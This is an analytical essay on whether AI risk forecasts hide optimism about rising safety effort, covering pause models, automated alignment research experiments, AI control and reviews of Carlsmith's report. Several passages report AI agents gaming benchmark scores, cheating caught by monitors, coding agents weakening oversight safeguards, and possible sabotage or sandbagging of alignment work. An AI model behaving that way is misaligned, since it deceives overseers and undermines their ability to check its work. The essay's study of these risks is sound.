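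The wait is longest when safety progress is fairly slow. Fast progress soon finishes the safety work, but if progress is very slow, more people would die from waiting than would be saved by it, so people who follow the formula launch at once and accept a 50% chance of extinction. Bostrom's other versions allow for people who care less about the distant future or dislike gambling with their lives, and these changes mostly lengthen the wait modestly.

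The version most relevant to late effort lets the rate of safety progress change. Before AGI exists, researchers work on weaker systems and make moderate progress. Once it exists, Bostrom expects a "safety windfall", because they can study the real system and use its abilities in their research. He divides what follows into four stages:

1. Very rapid progress for weeks or months.
2. Fast progress for about a year, after researchers have dealt with the easiest problems.
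3. Several years at roughly the rate from before AGI.
4. Very slow progress from then on.

For many settings, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause for a few months to a few years before launching it. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

If he is right about the windfall, late effort can achieve a great deal, because a month of work just after AGI would lower the risk more than a month at any other time. But he assumes the windfall, for plausible but untested reasons, instead of deriving it from the number of researchers or the problems they would have to solve.

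### If the windfall or the pause doesn't come

Some invented rates show how much the plan depends on both. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year until AGI exists, then at a rate of 90% a year for three months and 50% a year for the next twelve months. The table compares reaching AGI in five years with rushing there in two, and uses Bostrom's death rate to estimate how many people alive today would survive until after the launch.

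| After AGI exists | Risk, five years | Risk, two years | Survivors, five years | Survivors, two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15-month pause, with windfall | 8% | 11% | 78% | 82% |
| 3-month pause, with windfall | 17% | 23% | 73% | 73% |
| 15-month pause, no windfall | 26% | 36% | 63% | 59% |
| No pause | 30% | 41% | 62% | 57% |

Rushing always raises the risk from AI, because researchers lose three years of safety work. With the full pause in the first row, it still saves lives overall, because fewer people die of other causes during the shorter wait. With a three-month pause, about the same number of people die under either approach, and in the last two rows more people die with rushing. If the first and last rows were the only possibilities, the full pause would have to be at least 63% likely for rushing to be worth it.

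That condition is hard to meet. Bostrom notes that a leading developer can pause by using up its lead over competitors, which he puts at a few months. Anthropic has dropped its commitment to pause alone, and *AI 2040* gives only a 5–20% chance to an international agreement like the one it describes. A short pause would still achieve a lot if the windfall is real, because progress is fastest at the start. In the table, a three-month pause after a five-year approach cuts the risk from 30% to 17%.

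Soares had already criticised a similar plan in the post that gives his 25-year example. He imagined a researcher who wants to build more capable AI quickly and then stop at the brink, when many more talented people would be interested in alignment. Soares doubted that much time would be left by then. Even if the people came, he thought, they would not have the years that serial work requires.

Bostrom lists many ways in which a pause could fail or backfire. If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when they need it. If hardware and algorithms keep improving in the meantime, AI may advance explosively once the pause ends. He also thinks campaigning for a pause could either increase or reduce safety effort. Governments and companies might fund more safety research as an acceptable alternative to a pause, or AI companies might unite against the campaign and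 give safety researchers less money and influence.

In his last version, developers don't know how dangerous their system is and have to rely on tests. The starting risk is equally likely to be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, with an average of 50%. The developers first test the system after safety work has removed a fifth of the risk, which brings the average down to 40%. A system fails with a probability equal to its true risk, so a pass lowers the average to about 24%. But if every system would recognise the test and pass it, the developers should still put the risk at 40% after a pass.

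## AI systems as alignment researchers

Bostrom expects a safety windfall partly because AI systems could do some of the research themselves. This is the strongest form of the rising-effort assumption, because the capability that creates the danger would also supply the labour to deal with it. A developer could put thousands of copies of a new system to work on alignment within days, whereas it takes years to train a mentor through a fellowship. Adding people can't speed up research that must be done one step at a time, but fast AI researchers might, because they would finish each step sooner.

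### OpenAI's plan of 2023

OpenAI built its Superalignment team around this idea and promised the team computing power in July 2023. The team wanted to create an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then run it on a vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence. People would have to align only the first system themselves, and they could compare its work with the work of human researchers.

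Under the plan, the team would develop training methods for tasks that people can't easily check, for example by having AI systems help evaluate other AI systems. It would check the resulting model by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for signs of problems in the model's internal workings. It would also deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its methods could detect them.

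If AI systems do alignment research, each generation would help align the next, so mistakes could accumulate. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving alignment, a series of ten would preserve it only about 60% of the time.

OpenAI disbanded the team within a year, but the plan survived. OpenAI's September 2026 report, *Research acceleration*, gives March 2028 as the target for an automated AI researcher and notes that such a system could also work on safety or alignment. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at AISI, calls the approach a leading proposal for aligning superintelligence. In the version it describes, AI agents help build the evidence that each new generation is safe. Developers give agents the main responsibility for research once the agents outperform people at every relevant alignment task.

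### Why the same systems might speed up both kinds of research

Rohin Shah told Wiblin in December 2025 why he expected alignment research to keep up. The researchers he has in mind look at what is going wrong in current models, predict what will go wrong in the next few, perhaps a year ahead, and do fairly normal machine-learning research to fix it. That means writing training code, running experiments and interpreting the results, which is also how people make models more capable. So the same AI systems should help with both, if developers devote the computing power to alignment.

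Shah accepted that the two kinds of research differed, particularly at the time, but he expected the differences to be relatively small by the time AI systems could do research on their own. He didn't think people should prepare much in advance, because nobody knows what automated research will look like. A few years earlier, for instance, some researchers had wanted to add alignment papers to models' training data to make the models better alignment assistants. By 2025, he said, opinion had nearly reversed, partly because a model might learn from such papers to act like a malicious AI.

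The argument is convincing for the work Shah describes. It is weaker if alignment also needs new concepts that nobody can test on current models, as Nate Soares believes. The argument also concerns only relative speed. If alignment research is behind when automation begins, speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally leaves alignment behind, with fewer months to catch up.

### Two worries about automated research

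In the 2025 essay *AI for AI safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued that people should deliberately direct the labour of the most advanced AI systems towards safety, including alignment research and better methods for measuring risk and holding back dangerous development. He hoped for a "sweet spot", a period in which AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but not yet to take over.

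In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith set the target of an "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product), an AI system that can do alignment research as well as the best human experts. He thought people had a real chance of building one safely, but saw three main ways to fail. People might be unable to tell good research from bad, the systems might sabotage the work, or there might be too little time or computing power.

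Much of Carlsmith's answer depends on a distinction between empirical and conceptual research. An empirical researcher might test whether a new training method makes a model lie less, and others can repeat the experiment. A conceptual researcher might argue that a method will keep working on a system far smarter than any that exists, which nobody can yet test. He recommended automating the empirical work first and using the results to make the conceptual work easier. Empirical research could, for example, improve the methods people use to judge arguments they can't fully follow.

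John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, was much less hopeful. In early 2025 he argued that the most likely route to disaster was "slop", or plausible but wrong research. In his scenario, a company asks an early, powerful AI system how to align superintelligence. The system produces a flawed solution that convinces everyone who checks it, and the company goes ahead. This can happen without anyone being malicious, so a company that had worked only on preventing sabotage would be unprepared.

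Capability researchers can also fool themselves about an improvement, but they usually find out, because the next model performs badly and customers may complain. When an alignment solution doesn't work, the model may look fine until it is powerful enough for the failure to be irreversible. So it is hard to dismiss Wentworth's worry by pointing to how useful AI systems are in other fields.

### What agents could do by late 2026

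OpenAI reported in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction. It said these include tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for each human workday. However, agents did very little of the high-level planning, and more than half of their successes on four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention.

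In November OpenAI published estimates of how often agents succeed without help, which EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents succeeded 46% of the time in October, up from 23% in March. On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of the tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

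OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents. The rates would rise without any improvement in the agents if researchers had learned to delegate only suitable work, but would understate the improvement if researchers had become more ambitious in what they delegated.

A 46% success rate doesn't mean that agents do 46% of the research. Somebody has to find out which attempts succeeded, and the value of delegating depends heavily on how long that takes. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, a failed attempt is worthless, and the researcher has other things to do while the agent works. The average human time per task is then the time to check the attempt, plus three hours whenever it has failed:

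| Agent's success rate | With a 30-minute check | With a 90-minute check |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 3.8 hours |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 3.1 hours |
| 79% | 1.1 hours | 2.1 hours |

An agent at the October rate saves almost an hour per task if its work is quick to check, but if checking is slow, the researcher would do slightly better without it. The same agent can therefore be a great help in research with clear results and no help where results are hard to judge, even if it succeeds equally often in both.

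There is stronger evidence that AI has sped up capability research at Anthropic. The evaluation group METR spent 11 weeks there and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

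Nobody has published a similar estimate for alignment research. METR could compare models' scores over time, but a count of alignment papers or experiments wouldn't show how much closer anyone was to a solution.

### The work that stays slow

Computer engineers have a formula, known as Amdahl's law, for what happens when they speed up only part of a job. If AI does a fraction f of the work s times as fast, the overall speed-up is

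speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 80% of the work in a 100-week research project ten times as fast, the project takes 28 weeks, with 20 for the unchanged work and 8 for the rest. That is a speed-up of about 3.6 times. If AI makes only half of the work ten times as fast, the project takes 50 + 5 = 55 weeks, a speed-up of about 1.8 times.

Making the AI faster soon stops helping much. Even if it did its share instantly, the overall speed-up would be only fivefold in the first case and twofold in the second. OpenAI also expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up more of its researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. Computing power may become another bottleneck, since an agent that designs an experiment in a minute still has to wait for the experiment to run.

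The two companies' estimates are consistent with modest overall speed-ups. If AI assistance accounts for 80% of Anthropic's acceleration, it made work about 1.8 times as fast. That could result from speeding up half of the work tenfold, or 80% of it a little more than twofold. At OpenAI, the median researcher in a hypothetical survey would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep its coding agents. If output is proportional to headcount, that implies a speed-up of up to about 1.7 times.

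The formula also shows how automation could turn a lead for alignment into a shortfall. Suppose that, at the old pace, dangerous systems are six years away and alignment needs five years of work, leaving a year to spare. If AI speeds up 80% of both kinds of research tenfold, as Shah's argument suggests, the alignment work is still done first, but by only about three months. If AI speeds up 80% of capability research but only half of alignment research tenfold, dangerous systems arrive after 20 months, while the alignment work takes 33 months.

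Much therefore depends on what fraction of alignment research AI can take over. Anthropic tested this directly with two experiments in 2026.

### Nine agents on a problem from 2023

The April experiment used the problem of a weak AI model supervising a stronger one, which OpenAI's Superalignment team had studied in its December 2023 paper. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong one for a system smarter than people. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team, was one of the researchers.

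In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) used a model with 0.5 billion parameters to supervise one with 4 billion in judging which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. They measured how far each method closed the gap between the weak model's accuracy and the accuracy the strong model would reach after training on correct answers. If those accuracies are 60% and 80%, a method that gets the strong model to 70% scores 0.5.

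Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a score of 0.23, where 1 would mean closing the whole gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing their findings on a forum. They reached 0.97 after 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

Costs were similar on both sides. Two people working eight hours a day for seven days, at the $150 an hour that Anthropic later paid researchers for a related study, would cost about $16,800 in labour. But the people were tuning four known methods as a baseline, whereas the agents could invent new ones and submit as many attempts for scoring as they liked. The comparison shows that agents can make rapid progress on such a problem, but not that they are four times as good as human researchers.

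It was also hard to transfer the results:

- On mathematics problems, the best method scored 0.94.
- On computer code it scored 0.47, which was still double the human baseline. The second method that the team tested scored 0.75 on mathematics but made matters worse on code.
- With Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's real training system, one of the leading methods brought an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

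The last of these tests is the most relevant to aligning real products. Wen and colleagues tried only one idea, and they suspect they failed to draw out the larger model's knowledge. But they also found that the agents tend to exploit features specific to the models and data they work with.

The agents gamed the scores too. On the mathematics task, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak supervisor. Others tried many random starting points and kept the best-scoring result. The researchers had worked hard to prevent such tricks but hadn't predicted any of these. They disqualified the entries they caught.

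Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a plain-language account of the experiment, warns that the models' success doesn't mean they are general-purpose alignment scientists. The team chose a problem with a single objective score, and most alignment problems don't have one.

### Ten failures and 28 human researchers

The follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had a broader and more practical aim. It covered ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks already measure, including deception, flattery of users and invented facts. For each one, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to retrain a small model to misbehave less. Each attempt got about half an hour of training on one chip, and the agents could continue for up to 48 hours.

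The researchers made overfitting fairly difficult. The agents had to improve on several benchmarks at once, could not see the test questions, and did not know about a further, hidden benchmark. They also could not copy the behaviour of a stronger model, so any gain had to come from the method. For all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The methods the team selected for further tests also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

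For comparison, 28 people with at least a year's experience in technical safety research each had up to eight hours to propose a method. They had all written papers on the failure they were trying to fix. The best agent method beat the best human proposal on all seven failures that people attempted, after an average of 6.4 hours. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 for a researcher.

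This comparison also favours the agents. They learned from roughly 150 scored attempts per failure, while the people submitted an idea and never saw how it did. Luck alone will make the best of 150 noisy scores too high. In its summary of the deception results, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while people closed 20%. But the human figure is an average over six researchers, and the agents' best method was only 20% better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues treat the results as support for dividing the work so that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

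More surprisingly, giving the agents a researcher's idea to start from didn't help. Thirty new runs that began this way did about as well as 30 in which the agents chose their own direction. In April, by contrast, agents had made much more progress when researchers gave each one a different, vaguely worded starting point. Perhaps the newer model needed less help, but the newer agents also began by reading a survey of published research, so they were already drawing on a lot of human guidance.

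The improvements came with some loss of capability. The team rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but its tests couldn't detect drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. A company probably wouldn't ship a product that had become that much worse at following instructions, so somebody would still have to solve the problem Shah described of improving safety without violating other constraints.

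### A weaker model that trains a stronger one

If AI systems are to align their successors, a weaker system has to improve a stronger one. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 try this on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 sets of training data within about 60 hours. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap between the early version's score and a perfect score on a simulated audit of ten failures. The version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released closed 72%.

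This is the closest thing so far to a real test of OpenAI's 2023 plan, and it went well. But the two models were almost equally capable, with Sonnet 5 scoring 156 and Opus 4.8 scoring 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. The gap in capability between people and a superintelligence would be far larger. The agent was also selecting for a good score on the audit, so the 65% may overstate how much the model's behaviour improved elsewhere. Nobody tested whether the improvement would last through heavy further training on other tasks.

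The two experiments make Shah's argument more credible for failures that researchers already know how to measure. Progress on other failures could be slower. Chen and colleagues point out that some harmful behaviour may appear only when an agent has worked on a task for days. In two days, an agent can try up to 96 methods if each attempt takes half an hour, but none if each takes three days. More agents could run attempts in parallel, but each round of learning from the results would still take three days. Chen and colleagues conclude that alignment may improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

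### When nobody can check the results well

Bowkis and colleagues give the most developed version of Wentworth's worry. They argue that even without deliberate sabotage, automated research could produce a convincing but badly wrong assessment that a system is safe, which could lead a developer to deploy a misaligned system. They attribute this risk to "fuzzy tasks", which have no clear criteria for success. Deciding whether ten different experiments together justify trusting a new model is probably one such task.

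Human researchers also make mistakes on such tasks, and AI agents could make some of those mistakes worse. Developers train models to give answers that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain may be the ones people find hardest to see. Toby Ord told Wiblin in July 2026 that he expected at least one blatant error per hour of conversation with a leading model, plus others that only a specialist would notice. He compared the models' answers to persuasive essays and suspected the answers were becoming vaguer and harder to disprove instead of more accurate.

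Copies of one model are also likely to share blind spots. Suppose a flawed argument has a 30% chance of getting past any one reviewer. Five independent reviewers would all miss it about 0.2% of the time (0.3^5). If the reviewers are five copies of a model that either all see the flaw or all miss it, they would all miss it 30% of the time. A company with a thousand AI reviewers could therefore have much less protection than a thousand independent reviewers would give it.

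One reply is that checking research is usually easier than producing it. Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and verifying the agents' ideas than they would have needed to come up with them. Developers can also test their reviewers by planting known errors and counting how many the reviewers catch, or have people redo a sample of the work from scratch. Progress on using weak models to supervise strong ones might also make fuzzy tasks easier to judge, which is partly why Anthropic chose that problem.

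These replies work for mistakes that somebody would recognise if they saw them. Nobody can plant an error that no human has thought of, and Wen and colleagues themselves expect agents rewarded only for results to eventually produce ideas that people struggle to verify. They suggest training agents to explain their work clearly, which should help, although a clear explanation can still be wrong.

Checking also takes time, which the earlier calculation of overall speed-up left out. Suppose people spend c times as long checking a piece of automated work as they would have needed to do it themselves. The formula becomes

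speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s + f·c)

If AI makes 80% of alignment research 10 times faster, the research as a whole speeds up by a factor of about 3.6, assuming that checking the AI's work takes no time. The factor falls to 2.3 if checking takes 20% of the time that the sped-up work originally took, and to 1.5 if it takes 50%. A developer can get back to 3.6 by not checking, and competition would give it a reason to do so.

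### Assistants that may be misaligned themselves

The plan can look circular, because a developer needs a trustworthy AI system to learn how to make AI systems trustworthy. A system with its own aims might hide a flaw in its successor's training method. It might also do mediocre work on alignment while doing its best on everything else, which people would struggle to distinguish from a lack of ability.

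AI agents have already interfered with oversight in practice, for example when two coding agents at OpenAI weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour.

The usual reply is that an assistant doesn't have to be perfectly aligned to be useful. Companies get good work from employees they don't fully trust by limiting what those employees can do and checking the results. Redwood Research has developed a version of this approach, called AI control, in which a weaker model that developers trust monitors a stronger one that they don't. Shah told Wiblin that this was probably the most useful outside research for Google DeepMind. He expected the company to rely on such methods in the medium term when it argues that Gemini is safe to use internally.

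The second Anthropic experiment provides some support. A monitor read the agents' code before each attempt, and another searched the records afterwards. Chen and colleagues confirmed cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), and none of the methods they reported came from those 39. Most of the cheating consisted of rerunning the same model to try to get a higher score by chance.

The researchers acknowledge that those agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The agents often wrote down what they were doing, and the monitor used the same model as they did. A rate of 2.4% is low enough for people to review every case, but it includes only the cheating that the monitors found.

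Control is easier to apply to empirical work, because people can rerun an experiment without trusting whoever did it first. It is also temporary. Once the strongest systems can reliably outwit the trusted ones, the quality of their work depends on their aims. Carlsmith's sweet spot would end around then, so the plan depends on AI systems producing good alignment research before they become too capable to control.

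### AI labour that goes to capability instead

Shah's argument works only if developers spend computing power on alignment. AI systems that can do useful research won't necessarily be used for alignment, and a company racing its rivals has an obvious reason to use them to build a better product. OpenAI warns in its report that it "cannot assume that progress in alignment and safety will keep pace".

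Computing power can easily move from one AI model to another, as it did at OpenAI in August 2026. After early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, the company restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. Over the next week, the computing power used for training and experiments on that class of model fell by 59%. Researchers' shift to other models offset about 85% of that fall. The restriction may well have made the work safer, but it freed very little computing power for anything else.

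After the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks while it strengthened its safeguards. At the time of the September report, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and on governments to make safety rules mandatory (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). His call suggests that he didn't expect competition alone to produce enough caution.

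There is also evidence that effort moves to safety when a company is worried. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI's work on safety and alignment, measured in workweeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area the company tracks. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff moving into safety work, and the aftermath of the July incident. The rising-effort assumption predicts this, but the figure is a rough measure of where researchers directed their effort, and doesn't show how much of the agents' work or the computing power went to safety.

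People outside the companies can buy some of this labour. At the April experiment's rate of $22 an hour, $10 million would pay for about 450,000 agent-hours, roughly what 225 people work in a year. A large philanthropic funder could afford many times that. Anthropic has released the code for both experiments.

But outsiders can use only the models that companies sell access to, and can usually test their ideas only on models they can download. The April method stopped working when the researchers moved from small open models to Anthropic's own training system, and only Anthropic could run that test. A funder could therefore pay for a very large number of promising methods and still depend on AI companies to find out which ones work on the systems that matter most.

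## Whether the assumption hides optimism in a parameter

A forecaster who thinks AI is very dangerous can still publish a low risk estimate by assuming that people will deal with the danger in time. The charge of hidden optimism is that some forecasters make this assumption without saying so. In the identity R = q·r1 + (1 − q)·r0, q is the chance that safety effort rises enough. A low R can look like a judgement about the technology when it comes from a high q that nobody has argued for.

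The same charge applies in reverse to pessimists, who can reach a high number by assuming that people will do very little.

### The reviews of Carlsmith's report

The most detailed public argument about this concerns Joe Carlsmith's 2021 report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*. Carlsmith divided the path to catastrophe into six premises, estimated how likely each was if the earlier ones were true, and multiplied the results to get about a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070. A year later he raised his estimate to more than 10%, according to *Power-seeking AI and existential risk*, a summary of the report.

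Nate Soares thought even 77% was a little too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he explained that his view only required alignment to be too hard to finish between the time one team has a sufficiently capable system and the time somebody deploys one. He didn't expect it to be extraordinarily hard, but he called it "sheer blind optimism" to expect it to be easy enough to finish in that time.

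This criticism is mainly about r1, the risk that remains after people have made the effort, and Soares wasn't sure that it applied to Carlsmith. Carlsmith replied that he expected years of useful work on systems resembling the dangerous ones, with increasing help from AI tools. He attributed most of the disagreement to his "comparatively optimistic" view of many variables, including how easy alignment is, how gradually AI improves, how competent society is and how well people can correct failures. So he accepted that optimism about people, as well as about the technology, contributed to his low number.

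Daniel Kokotajlo, who put the risk at 65%, came closer to saying that the assumption hides optimism. He argued that a lot of optimism depends on warning shots, AI disasters that alert people without killing everyone, and that there are many ways not to get suitable ones. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher whose estimate was 9%, wanted Carlsmith to make warning shots a separate variable.

Carlsmith's fifth premise shows why that would help. He gave a 40% chance that AI systems would go on to disempower humanity if they had already caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. That number depends on how powerful the systems are and how people respond to the damage. Replacing only that number with Kokotajlo's 95% raises Carlsmith's overall estimate from 5% to 12%.

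*Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* collects the responses that Open Philanthropy solicited, including one from an anonymous software engineer on an AI research team. This reviewer put the overall risk at only 2%, despite being more worried than Carlsmith about how soon the technology would arrive, how hard alignment would be and whether a serious failure would end in disempowerment. But the reviewer expected warning shots and feedback to help prevent serious failures, and gave them only a 10% chance of happening, compared with Carlsmith's 65%. Replacing that 10% with 65% would raise the reviewer's overall estimate to about 15%.

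Most of that reviewer's reassurance therefore came from an expected response. But the reviewer gave both the number and the reason for it, so the assumption wasn't hidden, and anyone who disagrees can change the number.

### What Ord's figures imply

Toby Ord's comparison with Russian roulette provides enough numbers to work out how large a response he might have assumed. Two bullets in a six-chamber gun give a business-as-usual risk of r0 = 1/3, and his published total is R = 1/6. Rearranging the identity gives

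q = (r0 − R) / (r0 − r1)

This is a reconstruction, not Ord's own method. He gave no value for q or r1, and he may have meant the two bullets only as an image.

| Risk left after a sufficient response (r1) | Chance of that response (q) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1/20 | 0.59 |
| 1/10 | 0.71 |
| 1/6 | 1.00 |

Ord would need to think a sufficient response was at least 50% likely, even if it removed all the risk. If it left a risk of 1 in 10, he would need to think it was about 71% likely.

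Ord's comparison can also be read as having three outcomes, in which people remove no bullets, one bullet or both. The average risk is then 1/6 only if removing none is exactly as likely as removing both. Ord wrote that there "might just be time" to remove the second bullet, which doesn't sound very likely. On this reading, he must have thought it equally unlikely that people would remove none.

That is quite a confident view of society. His general reason for it is that people respond as risks escalate, but that doesn't show how large the response will be. He stated the assumption openly, but he left out r0, so readers have to take numbers from a metaphor to see how much he was relying on other people.

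The result is also imprecise, because Ord said that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* considers that range surprisingly narrow for this subject. If R were a third of his figure and r0 stayed at 1/3, q would have to be at least 0.83. If R were twice his figure, q would be zero.

### Four faults that the charge combines

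Critics who complain of hidden optimism may have any of four faults in mind, and each needs a different correction.

A forecaster may leave the assumption unstated, or may not state their actual estimate. A commenter under *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected to publishing only a lower bound on a probability. A lower bound is easier to defend and may be enough to justify acting, but readers remember the lowest number and never learn the forecaster's real estimate.

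Bergal introduced Rohin Shah's 90% as the chance that AI systems will be safe "without additional intervention". The estimate excluded only further work by longtermists, so it rested on an unstated assumption about the work others would do.

Shah was counting on people outside the field as well as other AI researchers. In a conversation reproduced under Bergal's post, a colleague worried that developers would notice deception early but wrongly believe they had fixed it. Only one person in charge of a big team would need to make that mistake. Shah hoped that shareholders, governments, laws, public opinion and the rest of the team would restrain such a person. His "no extra intervention" estimate therefore included much of society's ordinary caution.

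Counting the response twice is a different mistake, which readers can make even when the forecaster has been clear. Someone might see Ord's 1 in 6, reason that people will surely take the risks more seriously as they grow, and halve it to 1 in 12, although Ord had already made that adjustment. Double counting is harder to avoid with Shah's figure. He told Wiblin that company safety teams are "probably the biggest force" in making AI systems safe on a technical level. Those teams include longtermists, whose further work his 2019 estimate left out, and ordinary researchers, whose work it included.

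Pessimists can double-count too. A forecaster who expects companies to cut corners might lower q and then raise r1 for the same reason. But r1 describes only the futures in which effort rises enough, so corner-cutting that prevents this should lower only q.

The third fault is to assume that more effort will be enough. Soares imagined developers who discover that their AI system is drawing up plans to kill everyone. They retrain it until it stops producing such plans, although critics warn that this removes only the visible signs. These developers have put more effort into safety, but the risk is about the same. Carlsmith thought the heads of AI companies would react far more strongly to such explicit plans, but he was less sure about subtler signs of bad intentions.

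Finally, people compare estimates that hold different things fixed. MIRI's *The Problem* describes human extinction as the default outcome if governments don't halt development, and its estimate assumes no aggressive near-term policy response. That makes the estimate a warning, closer to r0 than to R. Someone could accept an r0 of 90% and still arrive at an R similar to Ord's. For example, if q is 90% and r1 is 8%, R is about 16%.

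Forecasters also estimate different events. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* points out that it is unclear whether Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for "unaligned" AI includes deliberate misuse or a slow handover of power to machines. When a reader asked Shah about AI catastrophes that don't involve extinction, he mistakenly answered about catastrophes in which no AI system works against people, and corrected himself when the reader pressed him. He also said that he and the philosopher Will MacAskill seemed to disagree widely judging by their numbers alone, but agreed about most of the considerations behind them.

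These mix-ups can't explain all the disagreement about AI risk. Carlsmith's reviewers considered the same six premises or a close variant, and their overall risk estimates still ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

### Whose argument has more steps

Soares also thought Carlsmith's method would produce a low number almost regardless of the facts. A forecaster who tries to be reasonably uncertain and gives every step a probability of about 50% would get 12.5% for an argument with three steps and about 1.6% for one with six, and Carlsmith's 5% is between the two.

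As a remedy, Soares proposed writing the argument for survival in the same form. For example, survival might require at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem and a research culture that handles alignment competently. Someone who gave these conditions probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% would get a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Soares stressed that these weren't his own figures. He wanted to show that the answer can depend on whether the argument lists conditions that must all hold for catastrophe or for survival.

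Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if one of the three conditions failed. A 30% chance of survival in those cases would raise the total chance substantially, to about 46%. He also argued that some claims do need several things to be true at once. For example, winning the lottery and then being struck by lightning during a shark attack is unlikely however one words it.

There is some evidence that the method lowered people's answers. Ben Garfinkel, one of the more sceptical reviewers, commented under *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* that his probabilities for the premises multiplied to 0.4%, when he would have guessed a couple of per cent. Carlsmith agreed that the structure might have biased the number downwards. Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44%, well below the 65% he believed. These are only two people, but they were at opposite ends of the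 debate.

The rising-effort assumption depends on five steps. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, there is a 33% chance that all five hold. A forecaster who writes out the steps to catastrophe but treats the response as a single step may make catastrophe look less likely than it is. Writing out only the steps in the response would have the opposite effect.

### The pessimists' assumption about people

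An estimate that holds safety effort at today's level also assumes something about how people will behave, and so far that assumption has been wrong. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences increased fifteenfold and the number of technical safety researchers doubled. A pessimist who presents such an estimate as a prediction has to explain why this growth will stop or won't help.

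Some leading pessimists have predicted that very little would change. Soares wrote that he expected AI researchers to be "about as competent around alignment issues as they are now". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) quotes a post from April Fools' Day 2022 in which Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity obviously wasn't going to solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard". The post was ostensibly a joke, but it directly contradicts the assumption that alignment effort will rise.

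Soares argued for his view by pointing to Covid, which he described as a $10 trillion warning about pandemics. He predicted that the world still wouldn't ban gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them, even though its benefits were doubtful and only a few academics were defending it. AI has far more valuable uses and far richer defenders, so he expected society to waste any warning it got about AI.

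Carlsmith found this example fairly compelling, and the weak funding for pandemic preparedness since then supports it. But he pointed out that the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl provoked strong reactions even though they were much smaller disasters than Covid. He also noted that a society can be cautious without being competent. People are often suspicious of strange new technologies, and a backlash out of proportion to the harm could slow AI down.

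Carlsmith then imagined a more extreme case, in which an AI system crashes the financial system and kills 50 million people with a biological weapon before anyone gets it under control. He could readily imagine this leading to research bans and to countries threatening to bomb one another's computing centres. Soares agreed that such a disaster might change people's minds, but thought it very unlikely to happen. In his view, a system able to do that much damage could probably kill everyone, and AI might pass very quickly through the range where it could cause such a disaster but not kill everyone.

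Their disagreement about whether people would respond therefore became, at least partly, a disagreement about whether people would get a clear enough warning. That depends on how gradually AI improves, which is a question about technology. So Soares's low expectations of people are less arbitrary than they first appear, but they are only as well supported as his view that intermediate disasters are unlikely.

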